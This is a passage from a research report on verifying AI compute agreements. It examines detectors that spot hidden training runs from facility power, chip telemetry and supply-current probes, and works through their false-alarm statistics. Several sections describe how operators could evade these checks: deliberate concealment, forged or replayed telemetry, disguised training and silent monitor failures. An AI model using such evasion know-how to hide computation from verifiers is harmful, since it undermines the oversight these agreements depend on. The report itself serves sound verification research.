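At that threshold, the detector caught every training trace when the pace drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler detector that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues' approximation of the optimal Neyman–Pearson test caught every trace, so a better algorithm could raise the detection rate by at most four percentage points against an operator who isn't hiding anything.

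A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings per second and each reading averages the power over at most half a second. Detection drops to 32% if readings average over a full second, because each one then covers roughly a whole rise and fall in power, and the two cancel. Taking only one reading per second lowers detection to 33%. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before it takes a reading needs about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search range.

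Existing grid data would not meet this standard. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Grid control rooms have faster data, but *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses one reading per second. That is still too slow for this detector, so a verifier would need to install its own meters.

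Some real training runs may also have power cycles too long for the search range of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers steps of one to ten seconds, and Choukse and colleagues describe power swings as infrequent as one every tens of seconds. The verifier can extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not measure the error rates of a detector that does this.

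Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate. Under the strongest form that Kimpson and colleagues tested, 13% of runs went undetected through a full day of observation. For nearly all of those, watching longer would not have helped, because the evidence did not build up over time. This concealment also meant that training needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. They measured that increase on a model with 30 million parameters, and it could be larger or smaller for a frontier model.

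Operators also have an innocent reason to weaken the signal, since large power swings can damage grid equipment. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that evens out the load of large training jobs. If smoothing becomes standard practice, the detection rate will fall even where operators aren't trying to deceive the verifier. Metering closer to the chips would recover some of the signal.

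### From many windows to one decision

Kimpson and colleagues reach one decision about a whole run by combining a site's windows in a *sequential test*, which updates the evidence after each window and raises an alarm once there is enough evidence.

The test first turns each window's score into a *p-value*, which measures how unusual the score would be at a compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues compare the score with those of 5,000 simulated compliant windows:

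p = (1 + number of compliant windows that score at least as high) / 5,001.

A score that only 1% of compliant windows reach has a p-value of about 0.01. The test then converts the p-value into an *e-value*,

e = 1/(2√p),

which works like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the site is training. A p-value of 0.01 pays $5, one of 0.25 returns the dollar, and one of 1 pays 50 cents. The bet is fair if the site is compliant, because every p-value between 0 and 1 is then equally likely and the average payout is exactly $1. According to *E-values* (2019), the statistician Vladimir Vovk proposed this family of conversions in 1993.

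The verifier starts with $1 and bets all its money on each new window, so its money at any point is the running product of the e-values. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains why this limits false alarms: in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one in two. By the same rule, known as Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying it by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The verifier can therefore check the product after every window without false alarms building up as they would if it made a separate decision each time.

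The likelihood ratio would also be an e-value, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) points out. But to calculate it, the verifier would need to know how probable each score is under a violation. The p-value requires only examples of compliance, which are easier to get.

If a window scores higher than all 5,000 compliant examples, its e-value is about 35. Two such windows in a row bring the product to 1,250, so the alarm comes after ten minutes.

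To check the false-alarm rate, Kimpson and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 simulated compliant days. It raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% per site per day. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.44%, which is consistent with the intended limit of 0.1%.

A verifier who watches a site for years should restart the test regularly. At a compliant site, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window, because most bets lose a little. After a year of compliance, the product would be so small that a new training run would take about 20 days to trigger an alarm, even if every window had an e-value of 35. Restarting the test each day avoids this delay, but each restart brings a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

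### False alarms across 200 sites

Suppose the verifier monitors 200 compliant sites around the clock. Each site produces 288 five-minute windows a day, for a total of 57,600.

| Alarm rule | False-alarm rate | False alarms at 200 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every window separately | 1% per window | 576 a day |
| Sequential test, restarted daily, at its intended limit | 0.1% per site and day | 73 a year |
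| The same test, at the rate measured in simulation | 0.15% per site and day | about 110 a year |
| Require alarms on two consecutive days, at the intended limit | 0.0001% per site and pair of days | about one in 14 years |

A secretariat could not investigate 576 alarms a day, but it could probably handle 73 a year, or one every five days. False alarms increase in proportion to the number of sites, so monitoring 1,000 sites would produce 365 a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, though many of those don't specialize in AI.

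Precision remains low if the verifier treats each alarm in isolation. If one of the 200 sites carries out a single undeclared run during the year, the verifier would also receive roughly 73 false alarms. But an undisguised month-long run would raise an alarm every day, while false alarms rarely repeat, so waiting for a second day's alarm would remove nearly all of them. The one-day delay matters little when a forbidden run takes a month, but much more when a very large site can finish one in three days.

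A stricter threshold is an even less burdensome way to reduce false alarms. If the verifier requires the product of the e-values to reach 10,000 instead of 1,000, the limit on the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% per site per day, or about seven false alarms a year across all sites. A run whose windows each have an e-value of 35 then takes 15 minutes to detect instead of 10.

Both remedies depend on false alarms being random and independent. If ten of the 200 sites run legitimate work with a training-like rhythm all year, they can trigger 3,650 false alarms, and neither a second day of data nor a stricter threshold will remove many of them.

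### Legitimate work that resembles training

Kimpson and colleagues tested a more elaborate detector against such confounders. They measured eight features of each trace and tried three rules for combining features into a decision. All three rules separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They also applied the rules, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, to five simulated loads that train no model. These included a repeating non-AI calculation, a power controller that switches on and off, and inference requests that arrive in a regular rhythm. Each rule flagged each load as training in at least 97% of traces.

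As Qian's proof implies, no analysis of the power trace can separate such loads from training if the traces are truly alike.

Several common kinds of work might produce a training-like trace:

- **Prompt-processing pools.** *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) lists several production systems that process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a prompt-processing pool under constant heavy demand may repeat synchronized bursts of computation and data transfer. The simulated inference has only brief prompt bursts at random times, so its 1% false-alarm rate doesn't cover this case.
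- **Bulk offline inference.** An operator may run a model on a large stack of requests at once, for instance to evaluate it. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded such jobs on a server with four H100 chips. Most power curves rose quickly and then held steady or declined, but a few of the larger jobs had pronounced intermittent dips. The jobs lasted 10 to 85 seconds on one server, which is too little to establish whether a hall full of servers would fall into a common rhythm.
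- **The chips' own power management.** On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found a cycle of 0.31–0.45 Hz that appears whenever the load varies. This is inside the detector's search range. It should matter less at a large site because the controllers of different chips aren't synchronized. Relative to training, the cycle should be about 100 times weaker with 10,000 chips than with one.
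- **Permitted training.** The simulated compliant site already includes small training and fine-tuning jobs, but they account for only a tenth of the peak load. The more elaborate detector flagged a training run in every trace even when unrelated work took up half the load. It would presumably flag a permitted run of that size just as reliably.

For confounders with a fixed frequency, the verifier could keep a list of the known frequencies at each site and ignore signals that match them. Physicists searching for gravitational waves similarly discard signals at frequencies where their instruments are known to produce noise. The verifier would need access to the site to compile the list, and would miss any training run whose power draw varies at a listed frequency.

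Permitted training is a harder case, because monitors can't tell from the beat whether a run will stay below the agreement's compute limit. The obvious next step is to estimate the computation from the site's energy use.

### What total energy reveals about hidden computation

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computation a verifier can rule out from total energy. Every operation uses some energy, so a site that secretly does extra work should use more energy than its declared work requires. This is difficult to check because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and a power meter measures none of these.

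On an A100 chip, declared work in a common 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule (picojoules) per operation. The verifier has to accept any total that an honest operator could have reached at the expensive end. If the declared work actually ran at the cheap end, the difference is available for hidden work. As a fraction of the chip's capacity for declared work, the hidden computation can be at most

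(h × (r_high − r_low) + c) / r_hidden,

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are its highest and lowest energy costs per operation, c is the uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The measured values were 0.132 picojoules for c and 0.51 for r_hidden. The worst case occurs when h is 0.42:

(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16.

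At higher values of h, the chip has too little time left for more hidden work. The result can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

The 1.16 figure is an upper limit and may overstate the problem, since it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the total energy of an honest run with that of a cheating run that did extra work equal to 0.41 of the chip's declared capacity. The most extra work that could go undetected using total energy alone is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of declared capacity.

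The verifier could lower the limit to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on its own chips. If it can also assume that hidden work resembles the AI computations in the study, and that the chip's idle power stays within a narrower range, the limit falls to 0.059. All these reductions require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, without which the limit stays at about 1. No method for observing clock speed is ready for use.

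These fractions are large compared with the limits an agreement might set. If hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, as training usually does, the basic limit is 0.66. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If that fraction held for each of 10,000 A100s, total energy could not rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations in about eight weeks. This estimate is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues relied on the chips' built-in energy counters and do not give a limit for a whole facility. Total energy is therefore a weak check on the size of a run, even when the beat shows clearly that something periodic is running.

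### The gap between simulated and real sites

The simulation's detection rate has firmer support than its false-alarm rate. Several groups have measured the rhythm of power draw during training, and Ko and Zhu took their parameters from published studies. They had no measurements from next-generation data centers to test their model, however. The inference model follows the published behavior of serving systems, but Kimpson and colleagues chose the size of its fluctuations themselves and have not compared the model with recorded power traces. The false-alarm rates of 1% per window and 0.15% per site per day apply to a real site only if the power draw of its compliant work resembles that of the inference model.

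The simulated false-alarm rate could be too high or too low. The model treats inference as one large server, whereas the power fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel. Real sites could therefore draw power more steadily and produce fewer false alarms. But the model leaves out inference whose power draw rises and falls at regular intervals. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) explains that a site's power depends on how its chips' shifts between prompt processing, answer generation and idling line up with each other. If they line up regularly, the false-alarm rate could be far higher.

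Researchers now have some of the data they need to test the detector. Vercellino and colleagues have published power recordings of training and inference at ten readings per second, fast enough for the detector. Their recordings of inference under steady demand include sudden drops in power. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) adds recordings from chips that handle prompt processing and answer generation separately. Running the detector on both collections would be an easy first test, but neither can replace measurements at the supply cable of a large data center.

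A verifier could also set the threshold from each site's own history. Chaudhary and colleagues do this for a related purpose, detecting when data centers in different places draw power in sync. They note that shared cooling cycles and demand patterns raise the normal background above its theoretical level, and suggest measuring it before a new data center starts training. At an existing site, the verifier would first need to confirm by other means that no large training run was under way.

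To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% per site per day, the verifier would need about 3,000 site-days of compliant data without a single false alarm. Two hundred trusted sites could provide this in 15 days, while one site would take more than eight years. Pooled data would establish the average rate across the sites, but a site with an unusual cooling system or prompt-processing pool could still trigger a false alarm every day.

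## Laboratory tests: recognizing training from chip telemetry and supply current

Measurements at individual chips give a verifier more detail than a meter on a site's supply cable, and researchers can test them on real hardware instead of in simulation. Two studies from 2026 each built a *classifier*, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort recordings into categories. One used the chip's own telemetry and labeled about 98% of recordings correctly. The other used a current probe clamped to the chip's power cable and labeled about 97% correctly. However, more than half of the recordings in each study came from training. At a site where training is rare, similar error rates could make most alarms false.

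### Nine counters, read once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia's chips already produce. Nine counters show how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and how fast data moves to and from the host computer. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip and gives the verifier no access to the model, its training data or its code.

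The study covers 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center processor. Training accounted for 867 of the runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling. The recordings total about 117 chip-hours, an average of five chip-minutes per run.

One reading a second is too slow to capture the beat that monitors would look for with a facility meter, so the classifier relies on broader patterns. It reduces each 30-second window to 166 numbers, such as the average memory use, the spread of the power draw, and how closely the power draw resembles itself ten seconds earlier. A *random forest* of 400 decision trees then turns these numbers into a probability that the chip is training. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, and the forest combines the results.

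Simpler rules can mistake other workloads for training. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, but a busy inference chip can do as much computation by processing more text. Rahman and Tajdari also examined how many operations a chip performs for each byte of data it moves. They tested 286 non-training setups on an H100, chosen as difficult cases, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. A rule based on that measure alone would have had a 35% false-alarm rate on these setups.

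The random forest did much better, labeling 98.2% of windows correctly across the whole corpus. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (its detection rate, or *recall*). Its false-alarm rate was 3.06% per window, and 97.4% of its alarms were correct. Rahman and Tajdari tested it only on runs it had not learned from. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

### Why some of the results are 100%

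Rahman and Tajdari also report accuracies of 100% on easier tests. The classifier made no errors on new runs of undisguised work when its examples included data from all nine chip models. When they withheld one undisguised workload at a time from the examples, average accuracy on the withheld workload was 97.6%. The 98.2% figure covers the whole corpus, including 421 training runs that they disguised.

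When one chip model at a time was withheld from training, accuracy on that model was 100% in eight cases and at least 99.4% in the ninth. The other chips had run many of the same workloads, however, so this test shows that the classifier transfers to new hardware but does not show that it can handle new kinds of work. This transfer also depends on having suitable training examples. Classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often correctly labeled fewer than half of the windows from data-center chips.

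The 97.6% figure is probably more relevant to a verifier than the 100% ones, because operators keep introducing new models and ways of serving them, and a verifier can't collect examples of each in advance. But the 97.6% figure combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for unfamiliar work.

The disguised runs don't directly explain the 3.06% false-alarm rate either, because false alarms come from inference and non-AI work, which nobody disguised. A classifier trained on disguised runs may flag a wider range of innocent behavior, which could explain the rate. If so, a verifier who prepares for more kinds of cheating may also raise more false alarms.

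### Precision when training is rare

The published precision of 97.4% depends on how much of the test data was training. Training made up 62% of the runs and, judging from the reported precision and detection rate, about 54% of the windows. The two shares can differ because some runs lasted longer than others. Training's share should be far lower at a data center that has declared only inference.

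The table keeps the classifier's two error rates fixed and changes only the base rate, the share of windows that are training.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5,341 | 141 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

At a base rate of 1%, three of every four alarms are false, and at 0.1% about 30 of every 31 are. For half of the alarms to be correct, the verifier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 3.06% to 1% in the first case and to 0.1% in the second. If the agreement permits small training runs, an even smaller share of alarms point to a violation.

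The number of alarms is as serious a problem as their precision. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so one chip that isn't being used for training would trigger about 88 false alarms daily, and a site with 10,000 such chips would trigger roughly 880,000.

The verifier therefore has to combine results from several windows, as in the sequential test for facility power. If errors were independent, requiring alarms in two separate windows would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.09% and raise precision at a 1% base rate from 25% to 91%. The verifier could also count flagged chips across a site, because a large training run occupies thousands of them. At a compliant site with 10,000 chips, the classifier would flag about 306 at any moment, give or take a few dozen. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would raise that number above 1,200.

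As with facility power, these remedies work poorly if errors have a common cause, such as software that runs on thousands of chips and is misclassified as training. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together and did not report a false-alarm rate for a whole site. They also left out several common kinds of data-center work, including inference servers that handle many users at once and large data-processing jobs, so the false-alarm rate for that work is unknown.

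### One classifier, different thresholds

The random forest outputs a probability, so each user can choose the threshold for raising an alarm without rebuilding the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to set a low threshold, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer runs. They expect a cloud provider to set a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

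Rahman and Tajdari weighted their examples so that training and other work counted equally, so the classifier's output should not be read as the probability of training at a site where training is less common. If the probabilities are accurate under that weighting, an output of 90% means that the data in the window are nine times as probable under training as under other work. At a site where only 1% of windows are training, that output raises the odds of training from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. An output of 99% would raise the probability to 50%.

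Under the Bayesian rule, the regulator's and the provider's thresholds could be far apart. Suppose that 1% of windows are training and all of it is forbidden. A regulator who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should require a likelihood ratio of about 2, which corresponds to a classifier output of 66%. A provider who considers the two errors equally bad should require a ratio of 99, which corresponds to an output of 99%. Flagging everything above 50%, a common default for classifiers, would make sense only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

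So a regulator who wants high sensitivity may still need a threshold above the default. Neither user can tell how many detections they would give up for fewer false alarms, because Rahman and Tajdari don't publish error rates for other thresholds.

### A current probe outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured supply current instead of reading the chip's own counters. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power cable of one H200, another data-center chip. The coil is a loop that produces a voltage when the current in the cable changes. They took about ten million readings a second in five-second recordings.

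The probe detects only ripples in the current at 34 cycles per second or faster, so it can't register the one-second beat directly. The strength and frequencies of these ripples vary with the chip's activity. Each training step includes an *optimizer update*, in which the chip adjusts the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this phase, and the current becomes quieter than in the phases around it. Inference has no optimizer update, so the quiet interval is a useful sign of training.

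Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 genuine recordings, in which they did not disguise the work. They used 17 families of openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. For each family, they recorded inference and three forms of training, ten times each, which produced 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training. The other 250 recordings came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data and idling.

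Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier represents each recording with 30 numbers, most of which measure how the signal's power is spread across frequencies. One random forest separates AI work from other work, and another separates training from other AI work. Accuracy was 97% on model families absent from the classifier's training data. It was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to 38,000 readings a second, so a verifier could probably use much slower equipment.

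Gargiulo and Kulp don't publish the false-alarm rate, and readers can't calculate it from the 97% figure. Some of the errors may be inference labeled as non-AI work, which would not matter to a verifier looking for training. An error rate of 3% amounts to about 28 of the 930 recordings. If all 28 were innocent work labeled as training, the false-alarm rate would be about 7% (28 of the 420 innocent recordings), and if none were, it would be zero.

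The inference recordings were also all made while a model was processing prompts, not generating answers. This makes the test harder in one respect, because prompt processing resembles the first phase of a training step. But the test doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake answer generation for training.

### A rule with no false alarms on its own data

The classifier sometimes labeled training as inference when the optimizer updates took up little of the recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for a single update. It measures the depth of the deepest dip in the signal:

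dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of signal strength / median signal strength).

A signal that stays level scores close to 0, and one that briefly falls to 40% of its usual strength scores 0.6. The rule changes the label from inference to training if the dip is deeper than a threshold and more than half of its power lies below 10,000 cycles per second. The frequency condition is meant to exclude dips that occur when the chip is idle.

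Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold at the lowest value at which the rule relabeled none of the innocent recordings. This choice guaranteed that the rule would add no false alarms on those recordings, so the result is little evidence of how many it would add on new ones.

In the appendix, they repeated the procedure more carefully, setting the threshold on some of the genuine recordings and counting false alarms on the rest. The table shows the results for three versions of the classifier. The last column shows what precision would be if detection were perfect and the only false alarms were those the rule adds, so real precision would be lower.

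| Version of the classifier | Added false-alarm rate per five-second recording | Added false alarms per chip per day | Highest possible precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from genuine recordings only | 0.6 percentage points | 104 | 63% |
| Also learned from disguised training | 2.5 percentage points | 432 | 29% |
| Also learned from disguised training; tested on new model families | 1.4 percentage points | 242 | 42% |

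These rates are imprecise because they come from only 420 compliant recordings. An increase of 0.6 percentage points is two or three recordings, and an increase of 2.5 points is about ten. Still, the comparison shows why a verifier should set a threshold on one collection of compliant recordings and measure the false-alarm rate on another. Otherwise, the parties could agree to a threshold that appears to produce no false alarms and then get hundreds a day from every chip.

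Even recordings held back from the same collection are a fairly easy test, since they come from the same chip, probe and laboratory. Performance can change sharply when these differ. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found that a classifier built using Gargiulo and Kulp's method, with disguised training among its examples, flagged every window of legitimate prompt processing.

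Deliberate disguise lowered detection in both studies, to 43% in the hardest case that a classifier had not encountered before.

### What each signal requires the verifier to trust

The counter readings pass through software on the operator's own machines before they reach the verifier. An operator who controls that software could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Forged readings would lower the detection rate without raising the false-alarm rate, so the verifier could not tell from an absence of alarms whether a site was compliant or sending false data.

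This is less of a problem when a cloud provider monitors its customers, because the provider controls the hardware. But under an international agreement, the monitored party may own the whole data center. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results would then hold only with protections that ordinary software can't provide. The verifier would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signature that prevents the operator from substituting other readings, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring program. In an application on Manifund for funding to continue the work, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman writes that weaknesses in the existing software could let an operator falsify the telemetry.

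Current commercial monitoring provides only some of these protections. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service uses a program on the operator's machines to send readings to the company. Cryptographic checks confirm that a chip is genuine and that its firmware and configuration are unaltered, but they don't by themselves prove that the power and utilization readings are authentic. The checks also work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of data-center chips, which excludes the H100 and H200.

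Even if a verifier secured all the software, it would still have to trust the manufacturer's sensors. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in power readings of more than 70 Nvidia chips and checked some of them against an external meter. They found an error of about 5% in either direction, which is 35 watts for a chip that draws 700. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power only 25% of the time. A random forest can still work despite these flaws if they are the same in the examples it was trained on and at the monitored site. But it can't protect a government that suspects a foreign manufacturer of building chips that misreport their activity.

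Baker and colleagues describe a similar choice between features built into chips and separate sensors. Built-in features could reveal the most about a chip's work, but they depend on suppliers that one side may not trust, and insecure chips might have to be replaced. Sensors can be fitted to existing chips, although someone has to manufacture, vet and install them.

With a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, the verifier can own everything from the sensor to the classifier. The operator can then change the reading only by changing the computation or interfering with the equipment. The verifier still has to know that the probe is on the right cable and that nobody has moved it or fed it a false signal. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require physical access and probably a continuous presence at the site.

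The probe also misses some of the power drawn by chips on plug-in cards, like the tested H200, because that power comes through the slot connecting the card to the host computer and not through the clamped cable. Yang and colleagues put the capacity of such a slot at 75 watts.

Equipping every chip with a coil would be a large job, though the coils are cheap. Rahman's funding application budgets $150 for one, so 10,000 would cost about $1.5 million, excluding recording equipment and installation. A verifier could instead measure a sample of chips, since a large training run uses thousands, but would have to prevent the operator from keeping the run off the sampled chips.

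The operator has to trust the verifier as well, because a fast probe may reveal more than whether a chip is training. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of AI models, and even text users had entered. The nine counters reveal much less. A slower probe might be an acceptable compromise, because the classifier still worked at 38,000 readings a second, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether recordings at that speed could still reveal this information.

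An external meter can also help a verifier check the counters. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that a desktop computer's chip reported with readings from a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every additional watt the chip reported, and readings typically deviated from this relationship by 38 watts. Such a comparison would expose a chip that reported idling while it ran at full power, but it would miss a forgery that kept the power readings roughly accurate and changed only the other counters.

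## Laboratory tests: checking a chip against its declared work

If an operator has declared what a chip will run, the verifier can record what that work looks like on the chip and raise an alarm when anything else appears, without having to recognize training. In November 2026, Kimpson published what seems to be the first test of this idea on power measurements taken outside the chip. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The false-alarm result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

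### Recording the permitted work

The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They doubted that ordinary classifiers would work between rival states. One country would have to train the classifier on its own chips and then use it on another country's, which might run different software and models or even be a different kind of chip. The monitored country could also disguise its training, and its government might accept a substantial loss of efficiency to do so.

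Under their proposal, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code. They confirm that the chips are running a permitted job, such as answering requests with a particular model, and record the power draw or other signals while it runs. After that, the verifier monitors only the signals. If these differ from the recording, the inspectors can ask to see the code again. This makes training harder to hide, because its signals have to match those of one specific job rather than just look unlike training.

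The temporary access is the most burdensome part. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site temporarily, with limited contact with their home country. The operator could keep its most sensitive requests out of the inspection, since power draw probably depends little on what users ask. But the inspectors still have to be sure that the code they read is the code the chips are running, and they have to return whenever the operator introduces a new type of job. Scher and Thiergart left several questions to future experiments, including how stable the recordings would be over time and how finely to distinguish between jobs.

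### How Kimpson built the check

Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of supply current in 62 runs. These runs were continuous, unlike Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings, so they could show how a monitor behaves over hours. All the AI jobs used the same small language model, which had 168 million parameters.

The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating answers and idling. Kimpson divided the recordings of it into three sets, made on different days:

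- **Learning.** A model learned what declared work looks like from 57 minutes of recordings, half of them of answer generation and the rest split evenly between prompt processing and idling. It saw no examples of training.
- **Setting the threshold.** Another 28 minutes, half answer generation and half idling, determined how unusual a window had to be before the monitor flagged it.
- **Testing.** The false-alarm figures come from a separate day, with 0.475 hours of answer generation and 8.35 hours of idling.

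The model is an *isolation forest*, a set of 500 decision trees that split the examples at random until each one stands alone. Unusual examples take fewer splits to separate from the rest than typical ones, so the average number of splits gives each five-second window a score for how unusual it is. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of the windows in the second set exceeded. Using the learning data would have made the threshold too low, because a model tends to score the examples it learned from as more typical than new ones.

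The monitor scores a new window every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row stay below it.

### What the monitor detected

On the test day, Kimpson interrupted declared inference with 192 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor had rarely flagged the stretches between episodes. When an episode raised a new alarm, the median delay from the first training step was three seconds.

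Kimpson also tested five ways of disguising training, and the check flagged at least 99.9% of windows for each. Most of those recordings were made during development, so they are a less independent test than the 188 episodes. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and none was the kind that had reduced Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate to 43%.

The results changed little when Kimpson varied the threshold so that between 1% and 10% of the second set exceeded it. At every threshold tried, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, raised no alarms during answer generation and raised at most four while the chip idled. So on this chip and for these episodes, there was hardly any trade-off between missed episodes and false alarms.

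The room for error is still small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and undeclared non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only at the first window of each answer-generation run. The lowest score in the hidden run that most resembled declared work was 0.658. Kimpson estimates that a different sample of threshold recordings could have put the threshold as high as 0.641, only 0.017 below that score.

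### What half an hour without a false alarm proves

The monitor raised no alarm in 0.475 hours of declared inference. To see what this implies, let r be the true number of false alarms per hour and T the hours of observation. If alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−rT).

A rate is implausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest plausible rate is

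r = 3/T.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 0.475 hours, it gives 3/0.475, or 6.3 false alarms an hour. Kimpson reports the same bound.

| Observation without a false alarm | Highest rate consistent with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.475 hours | 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day |
| 1 day | 3 a day |
| 30 days | 1 every 10 days |
| 3 years | 1 a year |

To support a claim of one false alarm per chip per year, the verifier would therefore need three chip-years of declared work without an alarm. That is about 26,000 hours, or 55,000 times the amount of inference in Kimpson's test day.

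Reliability engineers use the same calculation to decide how long to test a machine. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, gives the required test length as 3 times the target interval between failures if none occur during the test, 4.74 times if one occurs, and 6.30 times if two occur. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.35 hours of idling, so the highest plausible alarm rate for an idle chip is 4.74/8.35, or 0.57 an hour, which is about 14 a day.

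As with site-days at a facility meter, hours from several chips can be added together, so 1,000 chips could supply three chip-years in 26 hours. But testing many chips for a single day can't reveal a problem that varies from day to day. Kimpson found such a problem on the idle chip. On the day of the threshold recordings, 9% of idle windows exceeded the threshold, compared with 0.1% the day before.

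A good detector can also fail a test that permits no alarms. If its true rate were one false alarm every three years, a third of the target rate, it would have only a 37% chance of completing three chip-years without one. If the parties extended the test to 6.3 chip-years and permitted two alarms, its chance of passing would rise to 65%, and the verifier would still have 95% confidence.

Requiring three flagged windows out of five probably reduces false alarms by less than simple arithmetic suggests. On the test day, 0.6% of answer-generation windows exceeded the threshold. If windows were independent, three of any five would exceed it about two times in a million. But each window shares four of its five seconds with the next, so one odd moment can affect several in a row. Alarms may therefore arrive in clusters, which also makes the statistical rule of three only approximate here.

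At a site with 10,000 chips, even one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 27 a day, so the verifier would still have to combine results across chips.

The rule also applies to missed detections. With no misses in 188 episodes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/188, or 1.6%. This bound is much tighter than the one on false alarms, but it applies only to episodes like those in the test.

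### Loud and silent failure

The check depends on its *reference*, the recordings used to train the model and set the threshold. Kimpson made the reference incomplete in several ways and found that the monitor could fail in two opposite directions.

In a *loud failure*, the monitor raises alarms on declared work. This happened when both parts of the reference contained only answer generation. Idling and prompt processing then did not match the reference, and the monitor flagged every window of prompt processing. A verifier would soon notice the problem and could record the missing work.

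In a *silent failure*, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. This can happen when the two parts of the reference, the recordings used to train the model and those used to set the threshold, don't match. In Kimpson's example, only the threshold recordings included idling. Idle windows therefore received high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

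| Test-day result | Complete reference | Loud failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training, 188 episodes | All detected | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | All missed |
| Alarms started during declared inference | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alarms started while idle | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of idle time in alarm | Under 0.1% | 99.97% | 0% |

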